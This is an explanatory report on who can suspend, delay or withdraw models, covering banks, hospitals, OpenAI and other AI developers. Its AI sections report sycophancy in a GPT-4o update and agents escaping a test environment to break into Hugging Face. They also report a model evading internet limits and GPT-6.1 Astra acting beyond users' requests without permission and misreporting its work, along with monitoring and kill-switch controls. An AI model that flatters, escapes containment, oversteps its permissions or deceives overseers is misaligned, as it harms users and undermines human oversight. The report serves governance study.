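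Limiting the model's use can greatly lower the probability of a fault needed to justify acting. If the suspected fault affects only foreign payments, which are a tenth of the total, staff can take over those payments for $1,200 a day. If the harm would still be $60,000, this is worth doing when the probability of a fault is above 2%.

People will argue about the rule's inputs. The head of card payments may put the chance of a fault at 10% when the validators put it at 40%. The rule at least narrows the dispute to a few numbers, and the bank can settle the harm and the cost beforehand. It works badly when the worst outcome is very rare but very large, because nobody can estimate the probability well, or when money is a poor measure of the harm, as with a missed infection. A company must also meet any legal duty to stop, such as the deployer's duty under the EU AI Act, whatever the fallback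 costs.

### What can make the order impossible to carry out

A committee can't stop a model it doesn't know about. If a branch office has its own copy of a fraud model and nobody entered it in the model inventory, the copy will keep running after the head office switches off the original. The inventory also has to show where each model runs and who can turn it off.

Other systems may depend on the model. Suppose the bank's credit-limit model uses the fraud score as an input. When the fraud model stops, the score arrives blank, and the credit-limit software may treat a blank as zero, meaning no sign of fraud. It could then raise the limits of customers the fraud model would have flagged. The PRA expects a bank's inventory to show such links, direct and indirect. It also expects banks to warn the owners of related models when staff adjust a model that feeds into theirs. Stopping a model is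 a larger change than adjusting it, so these owners should decide in advance what their systems will do without the score.

The fallback may not work in practice. The plan approved with the fraud model may have said that staff would take over in an emergency, but two years later the bank may have moved most of the people needed for those 63 shifts to other jobs, and the rest may have forgotten how to judge a payment. The only way to find out is to switch the model off for an hour on a quiet day. Some managers will resist because of the small cost, but the first real suspension will be much worse if nobody has practised.

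Often a vendor controls the model. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 74% of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2025 had models from their electronic records supplier. Of those using generative AI, 85% had third-party tools. A hospital can usually stop its staff from seeing a vendor's output, but it can't bring back last month's version unless the vendor still offers it. Some AI features are also hard to turn off without turning off the product that contains them. According to Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), Jennifer McCaney of UCLA Health expects that nearly every product a health system buys will soon contain an AI model, and that no health system will be able to monitor them all. McCaney thinks hospitals will have to choose vendors partly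 by how well the vendors monitor their own models. A buyer could also ask for the right to turn off the AI features and keep the rest, which is much easier to get before signing the contract than during an incident.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't withdraw them. It can delete the files from its own site, warn users and publish a repaired version, but copies that people have already downloaded will still work. Because the developer's committee can't reverse a decision to publish, it should ask for stronger evidence than it would for a model on the company's own servers. Organisations that download the model can stop using it whenever they like, and they can keep any version they want because no vendor can change their copy.

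### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used a widely sold model from Epic, its records supplier, to alert staff to patients who might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In April 2020, the hospital's clinical AI committee had the alerts turned off. According to a letter by Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, the pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was producing spurious alerts.

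Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) write in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the University of Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient because nurses reported too many of them. They counted the alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's. In the three weeks after the first case, alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

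A numerical trigger might have worked faster. In the eight weeks before the first case, that share stayed at 9% or 10%. Over the next three weeks it rose to 11%, 15% and then 21%. If Michigan's figures followed the average, a rule to investigate at 13% would have triggered an investigation about a week before Michigan acted. The raw number of alerts would have been a worse guide, because it fell slightly in the first week after the first case as the hospitals emptied.

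Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the alerts were accurate. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and a perfect model would also have flagged a larger share of them. There was still a good case for stopping the alerts, because nurses in the first wave had little time to spare and even correct alerts would have sent them to follow a routine designed for bacterial sepsis. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Michigan's Karandeep Singh, an author of both papers, as saying that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

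*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) reported that the sepsis model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests. Much of its apparent skill may have come from noticing that doctors already suspected sepsis. A committee that brought such a model back as soon as the number of alerts returned to normal would have missed this problem, so committees should ask the same questions about a suspended model as about a new one.

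Michigan could act because the hospital was able to turn off the alerts itself, even though Epic had built the model, and had a committee that listened to nurses. The fallback was also simple, since doctors and nurses had recognised sepsis without the model for decades.

### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. The update had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

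OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a model update. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Even a company that runs its own model on its own servers needed a day for a rollback, so it helped that OpenAI had a partial measure it could apply within hours.

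Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try each new model by talking to it, said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

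Part of the reason was OpenAI's rules about what could block a launch. The tests that could do so mostly covered harm from malicious users. OpenAI used results on problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. Testers who felt uneasy about the model's personality could say so but had no recognised way to stop the launch. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good.

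The rule for acting on suspicion would have favoured the testers. If OpenAI had held the update back, people would have kept using the existing version and lost little beyond a delay to some improvements. When waiting does so little harm, even a modest chance of a serious fault is enough to justify it. Testers presumably feel slightly uneasy about many models that turn out fine, so waiting every time would delay updates, but a week's delay would be a minor drawback for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

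OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. A committee that approved each change separately would have missed the problem too.

The company did less well at informing users and following up afterwards. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed something odd had no official explanation. In its May account, it also didn't describe any effort to find users who had acted on the model's bad advice. That may be hard with conversations, but an organisation that can trace the affected people should contact them.

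OpenAI used "we" when describing its decisions to launch the model and roll it back, so outsiders can't tell whether a committee, an executive or a product team made them. The case shows that a company can withdraw a model quickly when its leaders want to, but it is weak evidence about what would have happened if a safety committee had wanted the rollback and the product team had not.

### Retirements, and how many organisations keep watch

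Well-documented cases of a governance committee retiring a model in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, though hospitals have dropped tools. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida describes dropping an assistant meant to guide patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when there were more suitable options. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, replaced a commercial clinical documentation tool with its own because of security and privacy concerns. In both accounts an executive explains the decision without mentioning a committee. Committees may have been involved, but executives can also retire a tool for ordinary business reasons, such as low use.

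John Muir Health, also in California, continued several disappointing pilots because the vendors kept improving them in response to its feedback. This may be reasonable for a pilot, but a vendor can always promise another improvement, so a hospital that accepts this reason without setting a deadline may keep a disappointing tool indefinitely.

A committee can withdraw a model for poor performance only if someone measures its performance. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from the US government's health IT office, found that 79% of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated or monitored at least some models after putting them into use. Only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Two-thirds said a dedicated committee or task force was among those accountable for evaluating the models.

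These figures probably overstate monitoring. About half the hospitals ONC surveyed replied, and each reported on itself. Another 18% didn't know whether they monitored their models, which leaves only about 3% who said they didn't. A hospital could also count one check a year as monitoring. Richwine and colleagues' results from the 2025 survey cover adoption and don't update the monitoring figures, but they show that 77% of hospitals now use generative AI, which is harder to monitor.

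Digital Health Insights reports that hospital executives who met in Los Angeles in July 2026 thought health systems had largely solved reviewing AI before launch, but had weak answers about who checks a tool eighteen months later. One executive described software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list. It works, but each tool brought permanent costs for training, governance and compliance that nobody had put in the business case. A committee could require the owner to include those costs, and the cost of keeping the fallback ready, in the approval request.

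## Who can hold back or withdraw a model at the frontier AI companies?

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models write most of their own rules about who may stop one. OpenAI has described its arrangement in the most detail. Formally, the chief executive or a deputy decides, a group of senior staff advises, and a committee of directors oversees the result and can delay a release. OpenAI held back training or a release several times in 2026. Each time, an executive explained the decision or the company issued a statement, and the directors' role is unknown.

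### OpenAI's committee of directors

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. The committee began with five of the company's technical leaders and four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI. They knew the models well but were checking their own and their colleagues' work, and the committee had no power to stop a release.

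After the committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, OpenAI changed the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes an independent board committee of four directors, without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. "Along with the full board", it would oversee launches, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

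OpenAI did not explain what "along with the full board" would mean in a disagreement. If all four committee members wanted to delay a model and the other directors wanted to release it, the committee could delay the release only if it can act without the board's agreement. Otherwise, it can still only recommend a delay, as in May.

The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised to raise money more easily. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed the change. Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, but not on the board of the business itself. He may attend all of the business board's meetings as an observer and see the information it receives about safety decisions.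 OpenAI also promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations in those decisions.

The agreements probably make the committee harder to abolish, since OpenAI would have to explain the decision to two state officials. They leave Kolter without a vote on the board that runs the business.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases" until certain safeguards were in place, and that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

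Published descriptions of the committee's power vary in strength. OpenAI described an authority to delay, Kolter an ability to request a delay, and O'Brien an authority to halt. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. Kolter may have chosen "request" to be polite, and the difference between a request and an order would matter only if executives wanted to refuse.

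There are decent reasons for the secrecy. Directors may speak more freely in private, and news of a delay could point attackers to an unrepaired weakness. But OpenAI could publish, after a year's delay, the number of releases the committee had held back. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the committee often refuses or never has. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that the commitments could be a big deal if the directors take them seriously, or could "just be the words on paper". He also thought it important that the committee be able to hire its own staff, presumably because it otherwise depends on briefings from the managers it oversees.

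Paul Christiano, who has publicly warned about the risks of AI, joined the committee in September 2026. Christiano helped develop a key method for training language models while at OpenAI, and later founded a research centre that studies whether a model could threaten the people who made it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave personal estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three. Christiano did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A director with these views is unlikely to approve a release out of habit, and Christiano has the expertise to question the company's tests. Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but outsiders cannot judge the committee this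 way while its proceedings stay confidential.

### The advisory group and the chief executive

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group does most of the work on a particular model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as a group of leaders from across the company who recommend what safeguards a model needs. The framework covers models that might help cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI.

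Each kind has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model has reached High in cybersecurity. The advisory group studies the evidence and might recommend that OpenAI block certain requests and tighten its security before launch. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation. The framework's decision-making rules define "leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This person accepts any residual risk and makes the final decision to launch. The Safety and Security Committee oversees such decisions, and the board can reverse them.

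The equivalent in a bank would be for validators to report to a committee that could only advise, with the chief executive making the decision. This arrangement is quick, and one person answers for the decision and can weigh a risk in cybersecurity against one in biology. But the chief executive probably has more to gain from a launch than anyone else at the company, and may reject advice to wait. The board can reverse the decision as a safeguard, which only helps if the directors hear of the dispute before the launch. They could not withdraw an open-weight release a day later, for example.

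In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, staff write down why and list the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. In this justification, they draw on recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

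OpenAI's framework calls for two of the most useful parts of an acceptance record, the reasons and the events that would reopen the decision. It does not call for a signatory's name or an expiry date. The closest it comes to an expiry date is a check every six months on whether to update the published report on each of the most capable models. OpenAI may skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, others under the EU's code of practice.

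The rule on doubtful cases is stricter. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, as a cautious committee would.

OpenAI's directors have a limited role in these rules. The company's lawyers manage changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* and present material ones for "oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. The text does not require either body to approve the changes. In September 2024, OpenAI said that the committee would approve its framework for model launches. That statement concerned a different document, so the committee may still approve the launch rules, but its role in the newer document is weaker.

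### "May be reviewed"

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in isolated environments, then employees use it for their work, and finally customers get it. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Its decisions on whether the safeguards are good enough "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee.

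"May" could mean that the advisory group sees only some decisions, in which case somebody else chooses which. OpenAI does not name the people who carry out the safety review or explain what happens if the advisory group objects. "May" also seems to cover the committee's oversight, so a model could perhaps reach employees without the advisory group or the committee having looked at it.

The blog post may mean only that OpenAI's most senior people need not discuss every small test, which would be reasonable given how many safety decisions the company makes. The *Preparedness Framework* also still gives the advisory group its role in recommending safeguards, and the post does not change that. But banks that send only some decisions to a committee write down which ones, because otherwise a model's owner would choose. OpenAI could likewise list the decisions that must go to the group. The list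 ought to include employees' first use of a new frontier model, because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it, as one of OpenAI's own incidents showed.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* reports that OpenAI said on 7 August that it was pausing some work on Astra, its next model, because it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" after internal tests.

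OpenAI then slowed training more broadly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks were over.

In EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman, the chief executive, explains that progress had sped up and that OpenAI had promised to step in when its models' abilities began to outpace its safety work. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, Mia Glaese, who leads research at the company, told reporters that OpenAI was committed to higher safety standards even when they slowed its own development.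 These statements fit the framework, under which the chief executive decides, but they don't show whether the advisory group had recommended a pause or the directors had asked for one.

The episode also tested a rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires the company to halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity abilities until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But by 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing had met the company's new security requirements and gone ahead, while much of the rest waited for upgrades. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

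OpenAI can fairly argue that it followed the rule, since the halt lasts only until the company has specified the safeguards. But OpenAI also decides whether those safeguards are sufficient and lifts the halt, so the rule's strictness depends on the company's own judgment. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the first public doubt about it, though the work on the safeguards may have been excellent, and much of it had presumably begun in July.

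The second pause came a month later, after a research model in training got around the limits on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's incident report, which attributes both decisions to "we". OpenAI also decided not to resume training that model. In a bank's terms, it decommissioned a model that had never gone into service.

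*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume training "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards. Again, "we" means the company. Training restarted on 1 October, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

A less visible decision in that incident, whether to stop the run, may matter more than the pause. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the model's behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". In August the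 company had told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this run, they missed the limit by about two hours. The reviewer had the information but seems not to have known whose decision it was. Naming a person on duty to decide would solve that problem more cheaply than new software.

OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that cuts off a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop it (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). A monitoring model can give the order as well as a person, so some stops no longer need anyone's approval. Before starting, research jobs in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is under control. Whoever approves those safety cases has a veto over this research, and OpenAI should say who that is.

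The pauses were expensive for OpenAI. The August security upgrades caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security, and the added monitoring takes about 20% more computing power on the work it covers. A company that only wanted good publicity could have done less. But OpenAI was also under heavy pressure from lawmakers, and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will stop training when they are worried, but little evidence of what would happen if only the advisory group were worried.

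### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI held back a finished model. AP (2026) reported that the company was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of two faults: the model kept working beyond what users had asked for, sometimes without permission, and it was more deceptive than GPT-6 about what it had and hadn't done.

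News organisations disagreed about whether this was a delay or a refusal. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI had decided against releasing the model. In November OpenAI listed it among models it holds back when it needs more time, which sounds like a delay. Meanwhile OpenAI had moved on to the next version, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement.

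The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra fall outside the three kinds of ability that the *Preparedness Framework* tracks. OpenAI seems to have held the model back because of how it behaved, as it had promised to do after launching the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. This time the company waited when researchers objected, even though its annual developer conference was the next day and a new model would have been welcome.

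This is the best public example of safety staff getting their way at OpenAI, but the accounts don't establish that Jain, who spoke for the decision, made it. The delay was also fairly easy for OpenAI to accept, because customers could keep using GPT-6 and the company had other models on the way. A refusal that left OpenAI without a competitive product for six months would be a harder test.

The table shows who is on record for each decision.

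| Decision in 2026 | Date | Who is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Pause some work on Astra | 7 August | OpenAI, in a blog post |
| Pause some training for two weeks; keep the largest run on hold | Announced 18 August | Altman gave the reasons; Glaese briefed reporters |
| Pause training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | September, until 1 October | OpenAI, in a statement and an incident report |
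| Abandon training of the model that got around its limits | September | OpenAI, in the incident report |
| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Jain, head of safety systems |

### Withdrawing a model that people already use

OpenAI's documents are clearer about holding back a model than about withdrawing one. The directors' committee receives reports on models after their release, but its published power is to delay or halt a launch. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, response teams investigate and contain incidents, and staff update a model's report if there is reason to think its risks are no longer acceptable. OpenAI can withdraw a model. Raj notes that the systems that serve its customers already have ways to take one down, and the company reversed the GPT-4o update in about a day.

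Suppose that a month after a launch, the advisory group learns that customers can easily get around a safeguard. It could recommend withdrawing the model, the chief executive could refuse, and the board could reverse the refusal. Customers would keep using the model during these discussions. A bank would let someone on duty limit the model first and discuss the decision afterwards. OpenAI now has a similar arrangement for research jobs. It may also have one for models that customers use, but its published rules don't name the person who could do this.

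### The other companies

The other large developers have similar documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight among the features the policies share. The policies differ in who makes the decision. The table gives the arrangements the companies published in 2025. Several have since revised their frameworks, so names and titles may have changed.

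| Company | Who decides, in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate" governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council |
| Microsoft | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Meta | A leadership team, which can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards |
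| xAI | Risk owners, whom the company makes responsible for particular risks |
| NVIDIA | An independent committee for the riskiest models; the head of the business unit for the next level down |

Anthropic's arrangement resembles OpenAI's, except that a second person has to take part. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes sure the company follows its safety policy and must approve decisions to train or deploy a model that the policy covers. In 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Kaplan understood the models and had the standing to say no to the chief executive, but he also led the research he was supposed to check, a combination the EU's code of practice advises against.

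The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group with no financial stake in Anthropic and the power to appoint a majority of its directors. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the officer had to share their decision with the trust and the board before going ahead, but they did not need either body's agreement. The trust's power to appoint directors is slower than a veto but perhaps stronger, because if a chief executive repeatedly ignored the trust, it could choose directors for that reason.

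Google DeepMind comes closest to having a committee decide. A model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels can go on general release only after an "appropriate" governance body finds the argument for its safety adequate. The weakness is that the company named several councils without specifying which one handles a given model. If some are stricter than others, the choice of council could determine the outcome.

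At Microsoft, which used to share a safety board with OpenAI, staff argue that a model's risk is low enough and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Executive officers "or their delegates" then accept or refuse the case, so it is hard to know how senior the signatory will be. Meta's leadership team has a useful range of options, much like the bank committee that can defer a model or attach conditions. But its members lead the company that wants to release the model, and no outsider has a vote under the framework.

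xAI names owners for risks, which helps when something goes wrong and someone has to act. An owner of one risk is not well placed to decide whether the whole model should go out. NVIDIA's approach would look familiar to a banker, since more dangerous models need more senior or more independent approval. At its second-highest level of risk, however, the person who approves the model runs the business that will sell or use it.

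None of the six routinely leaves the decision on each model to a committee of independent directors. That isn't necessarily a fault, because directors meet rarely and companies release models often, so a board committee that voted on every model would probably end up approving summaries. Such a committee is more useful if it hears about disagreements early and has a clear right to stop a release in response.

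### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of these documents. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria that they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The governance criteria include whether managers have a risk committee that meets regularly and whether the company has set rules for its go/no-go decisions.

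The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The elements most often missing included numerical limits on acceptable risk and thresholds at which the company would pause development. If a company hasn't said how much risk is too much, a committee member who wants to refuse a model has no agreed limit to cite, and the argument is decided by seniority.

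The scores depend on the criteria, which the researchers took from established risk management, so a company gets credit for having the kind of structure that a bank or an airline has. A small company whose chief executive is strict about safety could score badly and still make good decisions.

A larger limit is that the researchers scored texts, which can't show who attends a risk committee, what its members see, or whether they have ever refused anything. A company could raise its score by adding a paragraph that creates a committee, before the committee had even met. A text can also understate what a company will do. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its instructions, which someone who had read only the company's *Preparedness Framework* would not have predicted. The scores also predate the pauses of 2026 and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which might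 earn the company extra points for writing down its reasons when it accepts a risk.

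## What happened when committees were bypassed or lacked power?

The best evidence on what happens to a committee when powerful people want a model in use comes from failures that investigators, courts or departing members have made public. These cases are probably worse than average, since nobody has a reason to investigate when a committee quietly stops a bad model.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, 2012

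In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Traders in London had built up the positions for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank hadn't lent out. A Senate subcommittee and a task force of the bank's own managers both investigated, leaving an unusually full record of how the bank came to approve a model that understated the risk.

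JPMorgan limited the office's trading partly through value-at-risk (VaR), in this case the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in twenty. The bank's Model Review Group had to approve any new VaR model before the office could use it. The reviewers worked separately from the traders and could refuse a model or attach conditions. On paper, this matched the guidance that the Federal Reserve and OCC had issued nine months earlier.

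In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days running. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. The office already had a new VaR model in development. Its staff expected the model to give much lower figures, and they pressed the Model Review Group to finish reviewing it quickly.

According to the bank's task force, the model's developer had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he got. The reviewers compared the model's estimates with the portfolio's actual results for only some days in a two-month period. They saw that staff ran the calculation by hand in spreadsheets and considered this prone to error. A few days before the approval, they discovered that the model used pricing software they had never examined.

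The reviewers approved it anyway at the end of January, with an action plan that required the office to automate the calculation. The task force found that the reviewers had no grounds for thinking the office could do this in time, and that nobody checked whether it had. It also found some evidence that the pressure had rushed the reviewers and made them more willing to overlook the flaws they could see.

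The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate report, describes the new model as having artificially halved the calculated risk overnight. One cause was a spreadsheet error. The developer had meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the model recorded a move of 10 / 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 / 105, or 9.5%.

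The lower figure let the traders take larger positions within the limit. A position that had used $10 million of the limit under the old model now used about $5 million. The portfolio roughly tripled in size between the end of 2011 and late March, when the head of the office, Ina Drew, ordered the traders to stop.

Other measures besides VaR should also have restrained the traders. Another of the bank's models indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, close to the final figure, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". By February, the traders had also reached about 270% of the amount permitted under a separate group of limits. Drew agreed to raise that limit, writing that she had no memory of it and that it was old. By mid-April the traders had been over it for 71 days and exceeded it by 1,074%.

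The office's own risk committee could have stepped in, but the task force found that it met infrequently and that some of the office's risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, the finance magazine CFO reported. The office's chief risk officer, appointed in early 2012, was still learning the job while the traders built the worst positions.

Besides the trading losses, JPMorgan paid regulators just over $1 billion in penalties. According to the SEC, the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion on 10 May 2012 and told investors in the same quarterly report that its disclosure controls were effective. It also went back to the old VaR model that day, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

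The model's share of the loss is hard to estimate. If the reviewers had refused it, the office would have stayed near or over its limits, and someone senior would have had to decide every few weeks whether to raise them again. Dimon had just raised one, and Drew raised another, so the refusal might only have delayed the loss. But people outside the office would have seen the growing positions with each request to raise a limit, and the new model made those requests unnecessary.

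Several people lost their jobs, including Drew, and the board halved Dimon's pay for the year. The bank returned the office to its original work of managing ordinary assets and liabilities. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) recommended that regulators investigate any new model that materially lowers a bank's reported risk when the bank introduces it. A model risk committee could easily adopt the same rule. The new model halved the office's VaR in the same month the office had broken its limit, so it should have received a slower review than usual.

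The bank mostly blamed human error. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the task force blamed operational errors in the new model for masking the losses. The office's staff had believed the old model overstated the risk and had begun work on replacing it in 2011, before the breach. Drew told senators that members of the London team had hidden important information from her. These explanations may all be true, but they don't account for the approval, because the reviewers knew about the spreadsheets and the limited testing when they gave it.

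Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate subcommittee, said the operation "ignored limits on risk-taking, hid losses, dodged oversight and misinformed the public", according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). The subcommittee also criticised the OCC, the bank's regulator, for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly.

### Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said the companies had defined capability thresholds, and that a model reaching one would need review before its first release or a later deployment. They had used the process for GPT-4, among other models. Microsoft didn't explain what would happen if the board objected but one company wanted to go ahead.

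In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had cleared it. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by The New Yorker's Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users didn't know about it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also testified about the test in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026)).

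Microsoft has changed its account of its Bing tests in India. In 2023, it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using earlier models. When reporters later asked about GPT-4, the company at first denied having used it in India, but its spokesman then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version in a small test. He said the safety board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

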